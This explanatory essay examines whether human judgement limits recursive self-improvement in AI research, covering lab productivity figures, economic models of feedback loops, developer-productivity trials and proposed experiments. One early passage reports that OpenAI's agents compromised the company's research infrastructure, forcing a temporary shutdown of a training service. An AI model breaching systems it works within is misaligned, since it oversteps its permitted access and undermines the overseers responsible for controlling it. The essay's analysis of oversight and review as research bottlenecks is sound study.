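Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to be better at mathematics. Someone has to choose a question, such as whether saving the hardest problems for the end of training would help. Someone then designs an experiment, perhaps training two small models on the same problems in different orders. Someone writes the code and runs it, competing with other projects for a limited number of chips. When the results arrive, someone judges whether the difference is real and would also appear in a much larger model. Finally, someone decides whether to use the new order in the next big training run. If the new model is better at research as well as mathematics, these steps are easier the next time.

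Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, by the company's own count (Fortune, June 2026). AI also helps run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a large rise since January in researchers' use of AI agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them.

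People mostly do the first and last steps of the research. According to OpenAI, its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up very little of the text its agents produce. OpenAI sorted this text using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI considered the standard American database of occupations too vague for this purpose. One task in that database is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any step of AI research.

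The amount of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. An agent that chose every research direction in a paragraph and then wrote a thousand pages of code would appear to do almost no planning if judged by the amount of text.

Some human work is a fixed input. A research director who sets priorities every three months can do so whether the laboratory runs a hundred experiments or a million. Judging results is a per-unit input if a person has to look at each one, so this work grows as agents run more experiments.

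A human decision that takes few hours of work can also stop research. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. In August it restricted work on Astra, a model it suspected had critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers made up about 85% of that drop by running other models on the chips, so the restriction slowed the laboratory as a whole much less than it slowed work on Astra-class models.

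### How much of the work people still do

The laboratories have published several self-reported measures of AI's share of research. Anthropic's latest figure, reported in September by Campbell (2026), is that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work. This figure is hard to convert into human hours, because someone may still spend a long time checking work that Claude leads, and Claude may do most of the typing in work that a person leads.

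Anthropic also says that its engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. That would make research eight times as fast only if writing code had been all that limited it. Human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company cites Amdahl's law as the explanation.

Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, so people accounted for about 24% of the combined time. But an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour of running time than a researcher does in an hour of work. Many researchers also run several agents at once, which raises the agents' hours without showing how much useful work they finish.

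OpenAI's most informative figure for scaling is that more than half of successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If that share stayed the same, doubling the number of such tasks would double the number that need intervention. However, the figure doesn't show how much time people spent, and an intervention could be one sentence or an afternoon's work. It also leaves out failed tasks, on which people may have spent even more time. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes.

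OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest. Its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but they also have much more computing power than they did in 2025. The company expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks hardest to automate, in line with the Baumol effect.

Scientists outside the AI laboratories also seem to use AI most for a step they don't consider the most important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, published in November 2026, describes an Anthropic study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

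No laboratory claims to have fully automated AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company does not yet have a system that could design and develop its own successor without people. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions.

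### Two research projects run by agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people leave agents to do a whole project, which the laboratories' figures don't show. It used the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for chips and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agent wrote.

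The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistical problems, such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

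The agents began quite well, with hypotheses similar to the authors' own first ideas, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Its reviewer, a separate AI that saw only the finished paper, found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. Neither agent's reviewer ever recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again.

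Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of AI labour cannot explain the results. A researcher who spent ten minutes on the second day telling an agent that its test was too small might have improved the paper more than another $3,000 would have. Nobody tested this, and the agents might not have used the advice well, judging by how they responded to their AI reviewers.

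Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. But the study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions like these, rather than on raising a score that a computer can check.

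### How strong the loop has to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the loop would speed up by itself. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Better algorithms raise AI capabilities, C, and more capable AI helps researchers find further improvements faster. Ȧ is the amount by which A rises each year.

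An elasticity in this model is the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. It differs from the elasticity of substitution, σ. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capabilities by 2%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%, the loop through capabilities has a strength of 2 × 0.5, or 1.

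Past discoveries also affect later ones directly. They provide new tools but use up the easy ideas. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise the rate of discovery by 0.4% through this direct effect. Growth speeds up by itself if

direct effect + (algorithms to capabilities × capabilities to discovery) > 1

In the example, the total is 0.4 + 1, or 1.4. If algorithms become 10% better, the yearly improvement rises by about 14%. Because the improvement grows by more than the algorithms do, a growth rate of 50% a year becomes about 52%. If the total were 0.8, the yearly improvement would rise by only 8%, and growth would slow from 50% to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration when the total is above one with the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs held fixed.

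The direct effect is well below one in industries from farming to computer chips, which is why steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Full automation of research would not guarantee acceleration, because progress would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

### An essential human step in the loop

The elasticities can change as AI does more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that progress could run short of human labour if AI agents can help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste in choosing problems. They cite a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, for the point that bottlenecks make additional computing power for AI researchers less valuable if human labour doesn't grow with it. (Benjamin Jones is one of the two Joneses who wrote with Aghion. The other,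 Charles Jones, is the one who writes about weak links.)

The CES function shows how this would happen. Suppose research effort combines human judgement and AI work with equal weights, σ is 0.5, and the amount of human judgement never changes. Suppose also that 1% higher capabilities add 1% to the AI work, and that discoveries rise in proportion to research effort. With the other elasticities from the example above, the loop weakens like this:

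| AI work | Research effort | Elasticity from capabilities to discovery | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Self-sustaining acceleration ends when AI work reaches about 2.3 times its starting amount. Anyone who measured the loop before then would find a total above one and might wrongly expect the acceleration to continue.

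If σ were one, the elasticity would stay at 0.5 and the acceleration would continue. The acceleration would also continue if human judgement grew as fast as AI work, either because the laboratory hired more researchers or because AI helped them judge results faster. If people only had to choose a direction that served any number of experiments, their work would be a fixed input and the table would not apply.

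AI could also take over the judgement. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, concludes that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one of its simulations, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

In the example above, "fast enough" means that by the time there is ten times as much AI work, AI has taken over enough of the judging to cut the weight on human judgement from 50% to about 9%. This keeps the elasticity at 0.5. The two papers, both of which Halperin worked on, are therefore compatible. Neither shows whether AI will learn to judge research that quickly, and the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied suggest that judgement is lagging behind engineering.

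### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the real loop is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to this score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% better. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must therefore raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

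For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. If replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, Anthropic would meet the condition.

The current productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

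Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, since people were judging their own productivity. It also describes the effect on human tasks, which are only part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour has the same share of research costs and σ is one, making labour four times as productive would raise total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, because the staff rated their productivity around the time of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

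However, 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and the latest models may contribute more per point than the early ones did. If each of the first eight points raised productivity by only 1%, each of the last eight must have raised it by about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

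The threshold is just as uncertain as the 9%. The estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year covers only pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. One estimate for the whole training process is tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would be about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. If research inputs had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would be about 23%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research inputs may well be growing faster now.

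Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence on how much capabilities raise research effort, and they list data they would like laboratories to publish. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration and don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

An acceleration could also begin and then fade. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a program run faster. By Amdahl's law, such gains add less and less to overall training efficiency unless the other parts of training improve too. Some parts also have a natural limit, since a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

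### Human checks that add time

So far the human step has limited the amount of research. It could instead make each trip round the loop take longer, as a compulsory safety review before training would. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats these effects separately. His model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

reproduction number = share of gains that get through × potential gain / rate at which research gets harder

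A small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if the reproduction number is above one, but its effect dies away if the number is below one. The formula doesn't include the length of the cycle, so a delay cannot by itself stop improvements from building on one another, though it does limit how fast they build up. When research is otherwise very fast, an improvement multiplies by at most the reproduction number in each cycle.

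For example, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, an improvement could grow 2.25-fold in a year. A safety review that added three months to each cycle would cut this to about 1.7-fold. But if reviewers could examine only half of the useful changes that AI proposed, and the laboratory discarded the rest, the reproduction number would fall to 0.75 and the improvements would stop reinforcing one another.

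Burtsev argues that a laboratory can keep many people in the loop without weakening it much if they evaluate and integrate AI's work efficiently. A highly automated laboratory may still have a weak loop if most of what its agents produce fails evaluation. He also notes that human review can become a bottleneck as the volume of work grows, which would reduce the share of gains that gets through.

### Limits that remain without people

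Even if AI did every step of research, it could not do all the steps at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling both workers and machines can at least double the output of goods, since the added workers and machines can repeat what the existing ones do. But a research team that repeats another team's work adds almost nothing, because the discovery has already been made.

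More researchers help only if they can divide the work, avoid duplicating it and combine what they find. Many experiments also have to wait for earlier ones. If each training run in a series takes a week and its design depends on the previous result, a laboratory can complete at most 52 runs of that series in a year, however many AI researchers it has. More chips would let it run several series at once, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten any one of them.

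AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and need no training. But the copies may also make the same mistakes as each other. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied.

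Whether automating research leads to an explosion depends on how fast people or AI improve what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing and combining research. If these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual prediction of an explosion stands. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

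Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the more important limit, so historical data provide little evidence about which of these cases would apply. This also makes a future slowdown harder to interpret. A laboratory that added a million AI researchers and saw little extra progress might be waiting for its human staff to judge the results, or for experiments that nobody could run any sooner.

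## Why the claim is hard to test in machine-learning feedback loops

Suppose one process makes M units a day from M machines and needs no people. Another makes either M units or 100 times its number of people, whichever is smaller. Each starts with ten machines and ten people, and the number of machines doubles every year:

| Year | Machines | Output of the process that needs no people | Output of the process that needs people |
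|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 2,560 | 1,000 |

The two sets of records differ only once there are more than 100 machines per person, so they are identical after six years. Sending three of the ten people home in year six would not reveal the difference, because the remaining seven are enough for 700 machines. No amount of data from before the limit is passed can show which process produced the records.

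Real processes usually slow down more gradually. If people and machines are complements with σ at 0.5, and the ceiling is still 1,000 units, 100 machines already produce 9% less than 100 units. A manager who could count output exactly would notice this about three years before the number of machines reached 1,000, but nobody can measure the output of AI research that precisely. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so a 9% shortfall would be too small to detect. A larger shortfall could have other causes, such as a lack of chips or harder problems.

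According to a METR note, the most uncertain link in Cunningham and colleagues' model is how strongly more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate one of the missing numbers from the records of AI laboratories. They asked whether AI research could keep accelerating if the supply of chips stayed fixed. In their model,

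yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power used for experiments, and L is the thinking done by people and AI. F is a CES function that combines K and L into research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect later ones, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. If λ is 0.8, for example, doubling research effort raises the rate of discovery by 74%.

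Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI has become a perfect substitute for human researchers. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows with A. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiments' computing power and thinking:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Left-hand side if φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 |
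|---|---|---|
| Above one | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 |
| Exactly one | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8 |
| Below one | φ > 1 | 0.4 |

Here γ is the weight on computing power in F. With these example values, growth explodes only if σ is above one. If σ is below one, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if φ were above one, in which case a team of constant size could set off the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

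The conditions assume that better algorithms do not reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency also let the same chips run twice as many experiments, both inputs would grow together and the condition would be φ + λ > 1 for any value of σ.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that laboratories minimise their costs. When researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory should use more computing power per researcher, and σ measures how much more:

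ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

H is the number of staff, w is their average pay and r is the price of computing power. The estimate of σ is 2.58, based on 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This means that when pay doubles relative to the price of computing power, computing power per person tends to be about six times as high. On this estimate, thinking is a good substitute for experiments, perhaps because careful researchers can learn more from fewer or smaller experiments.

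Whitfill and Wu also test a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. They measure the input as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power used to train its models. They estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

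The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper for a laboratory, researchers' pay stays the same, and each researcher ends up with 30 times as much computing power. Computing power per researcher has risen proportionally more than its price has fallen, which implies a σ of about 1.5. Now suppose that the largest models also need 30 times as much computing power to train. Each frontier-sized experiment then costs three times as much as before, but each researcher can still run the same number of them, so σ is zero when measured in experiments.

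The second calculation requires knowing how much computing power laboratories used for research, which they rarely publish. Whitfill and Wu rely on a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they apply this ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If the made-up laboratory also kept the same staff, the assumption alone would produce a σ of zero.

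An error in the assumed ratio of research computing to training computing would affect the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over time. If research computing had fallen from a third of training computing to a ninth, each researcher in the example would have ten times as much computing power instead of 30 times, and a third as many frontier-sized experiments. Both methods would then give a σ of exactly one. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 90% of the company's research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of training, which is a further reason to doubt that anyone outside the company knows the ratio.

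The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. The estimates for frontier experiments stay near or below zero in every check. They have better data for the simpler version, but they point out that if that version were correct, allowing for the size of frontier models should not have changed σ.

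A small error in σ greatly changes the predicted speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If the two inputs have equal weights, a σ of 0.5 would make it only twice as fast. The difference between those two values of σ is smaller than the standard error of either of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates, once they allow for the poor quality of the data.

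Even a precise estimate of σ would be only indirect evidence about the human input. Whitfill and Wu measure how well thinking replaces computing power, and they assume that AI thinking replaces human thinking perfectly. They also assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, so their data contain no cases of AI replacing people. A laboratory with a σ of 2.58 between thinking and experiments could still need a person to judge every result, while one with a σ of zero could need more chips but no people.

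### Why more records may not help

Longer records of the same kind would not solve most of these problems, partly because a laboratory's inputs tend to grow together. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency have each recently grown roughly threefold a year. That history is consistent with discoveries coming entirely from people, entirely from computing power, or only from the two together. Distinguishing these theories would require a period in which one input grew and the others did not.

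*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates from data on OpenAI since late 2022 that computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. These figures imply that doubling all research inputs slightly less than doubles algorithmic efficiency, which puts the loop close to the threshold for an explosion. But if chips stay fixed while AI labour grows, and σ is one, the paper divides this return by three, which puts the loop far below the threshold. OpenAI's data cannot show whether σ is one, because its chips have never stayed fixed.

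Those records also leave out people who work elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which language models use but which came largely from computer vision research. If a laboratory's models improve because of ideas from universities, a study of the laboratory's staff will credit the wrong people. It will also miss a human input that might not grow when the laboratory adds agents.

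Laboratories also choose their inputs in response to progress. If a new training method works well, managers may hire more people and buy more chips. The records will then contain more people alongside faster progress, although the progress came first. Comparisons within a laboratory have the same problem. Human review will look more useful than it is if managers send their best reviewers to the most promising projects, and harmful if they send them to projects in trouble.

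Whitfill and Wu tried to reduce this problem by using only pay differences that came from general wage levels near each laboratory, which AI progress is unlikely to have caused. Their estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. This gives some reassurance about pay, but using local wages cannot correct errors in the measure of research computing.

Some of the most important human decisions barely appear in records of hours worked or code written. Suppose a laboratory's thousand researchers work two million hours a year, and its director spends two hours a month deciding which large training run to fund. Those 24 hours a year are about 0.001% of the total and produce no code. If a bad choice would waste a month of the laboratory's computing power, the decisions matter far more than their share of hours. But if the director has always made them, the records contain no months without them to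 use as a comparison. With only 12 decisions a year, even a deliberate experiment would take a long time to give a clear answer.

Progress becomes hard to measure when models approach the top score on a test. If a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, its successor can score only one point higher, however much better it is. The flattening scores look like research slowing down for lack of human judgement. Harder tests help, but they may measure something different. Cunningham and colleagues write that, in recent reports by AI developers, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often failed at complex debugging. Such results are difficult to combine into one measure of research ability.

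Much of the best information comes from laboratories grading their own models, sometimes with very small samples. METR (2026) notes that the staff surveys Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and that the one for Mythos Preview was a poll of 130 people on Slack. When an AI system does the grading, it can overlook human work. If people intervene in 65% of tasks and the grader misses a fifth of the interventions, the laboratory will report 52%.

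Outsiders can sometimes check these figures, but only by adding assumptions. In a July 2026 note on METR's website, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers there achieve. The conclusion may well be right, but different assumptions about the value of extra code would give a different number.

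### What trials of AI assistance measure

Random assignment solves the problem of managers choosing where to use AI. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, and on average they overestimated the time it saved them by about 40 percentage points.

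That result is for tools that are now well over a year old. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither group's result is clearly different from zero.

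METR considers these figures an unreliable guide to the current effect because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

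To see how large this bias could be, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take ten hours each by hand and nine with AI, and the other four take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 140 hours to 62, a saving of 56%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial finds a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though the trial cannot show by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and raises the overall estimate from 6% to about 20% by adjusting for missing tasks and developers. The paper deliberately uses values that favour a large effect and does not present 20% as a best guess.

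The time spent on each task has become harder to record because some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with set tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and detecting the same effect would require more participants.

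Surveys cost less than trials and can reach people who would never give up AI for a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who said that AI made them about three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. A researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not be worth a week's work. The estimates of value are closer to what matters for AI progress, though they may also be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

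But even a perfect trial of this kind would not show whether the human input limits scaling, because people do the task in both groups, with AI in one and without it in the other. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes of writing code and ten minutes of checking it. If AI writes the code almost instantly, the measured time falls from 60 minutes to about ten. The result would be the same whether a person will always have to do the checking or the next model will make that unnecessary.

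The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, has a record that anyone can inspect, unlike a laboratory's internal figures. METR has classified which improvements came from people and which from agents. But the organisers chose the question and the score, so the contest cannot show how well agents would choose research questions themselves.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

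A laboratory does not have to wait until it has more agents than its staff can supervise. It can give a few randomly chosen researchers far more agents than everyone else and see whether their useful output keeps rising. Suppose each agent produces one result a week and a researcher can check 40. Useful results per week would depend on what limits the work:

| Agents and people | If a person must check every result | If nobody needs to check | If there are chips for only 40 experiments |
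|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, one researcher | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 agents, one researcher | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 160 agents, one researcher | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| 160 agents, two researchers | 80 | 160 | 40 |

A test that stopped at 40 agents wouldn't show whether there is a limit, for the same reason that the six years of records in the opening example didn't. At 160 agents, a limit appears, but the cause could be human checking or a shortage of chips. Adding a second researcher distinguishes between them. The test has to measure an outcome that matters, such as whether a change improves a larger model, because agents can easily produce more code or more experiments of little value.

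This test could also understate what the extra agents achieve, because researchers talk to one another and a discovery by a team with 160 agents may soon help a team with ten. Assigning teams to unrelated problems would reduce the sharing but make their results harder to compare.

The laboratory could also assign human review at random, sending half of its agents' proposed changes to a person and accepting or rejecting the rest on automatic tests alone. It could later compare how the accepted changes performed. The software company whose developers doubled their output also let many changes through without careful review, but it didn't choose them at random, and they may have been the easiest ones.

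A laboratory with many agents could manage the number of changes needed. If 3% of reviewed changes and 5% of unreviewed ones were faulty, about 1,500 in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 changes would probably not appear. For that reason, and because some mistakes could be dangerous, a laboratory should keep changes to security and safety systems out of the lottery that decides which changes are reviewed. The results would then apply only to ordinary research.

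A laboratory could test the value of human judgement about what to study by running sets of three projects with the same model, question and budget. A researcher would choose the experiments in the first, agents would choose them in the second, and a researcher would give the agents ten minutes of advice a day in the third. The two projects that Kirgis and colleagues left to agents had no such comparison, and their graders knew that AI had written the papers. Graders who did not know how each project had been run would give a fairer result. If ten minutes of advice a day were enough to make a failing project succeed, human judgement would still be essential, but one person could guide dozens of projects.

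Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now be more useful than further modelling or statistics, because researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power to see how much a shortage of chips slows discovery. They would also test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and computing power is less likely to be the limit. Other experiments would measure how much progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms.

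They do not expect experiments to settle the matter. Testing a method at the scale of the largest models requires enough computing power to train one, which very few organisations have. A commenter on the essay doubts that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing the tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. That would be a more direct way to predict when the human work will disappear, but it would not show how much the work limits progress in the meantime.

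### What laboratories could publish

Several useful figures already exist inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues list the ones they would most like to see:

| Figures they want | What the figures would help to show |
|---|---|
| Training computing power of models since 2024 | How fast algorithms are really improving |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | Which kinds of human work grow with research |
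| Spending on experiments and on running AI for research, by field and over time | Whether chips or labour limit progress |
| Total research spending, with an index of the prices laboratories pay | How fast research effort is growing |
| Results of AI systems working alone on real training problems | How much research AI can do without people |
| Trials that measure the benefit of a more capable model | Whether each new model speeds up research more than the last |

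Another proposed experiment would have laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the expense. This would be a good way to study the need for computing power, but it would not show whether a small human input can limit scaling, because it assumes that AI can replace people.

The easiest proposed test is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, but their answers would have to be very accurate. If the two inputs have equal weights, doubling one of them raises research effort by 41% when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is one and by 33% when it is 0.5. Few managers could reliably tell those apart. The difference is much clearer for a tenfold increase, which would raise effort by 216% in the first case and 82% in the second, but few managers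 have seen one input grow tenfold while the other stayed the same.

To track the human input, a laboratory could publish the number of accepted results and the hours people spent on each one every few months. If the number of results grew tenfold while the hours per result stayed the same, the work would be a per-unit input for now, whereas if total hours stayed the same, it would look like a fixed input. The laboratory would also need to report how many results later turned out to be wrong, since hours per result can fall because people have stopped checking carefully.
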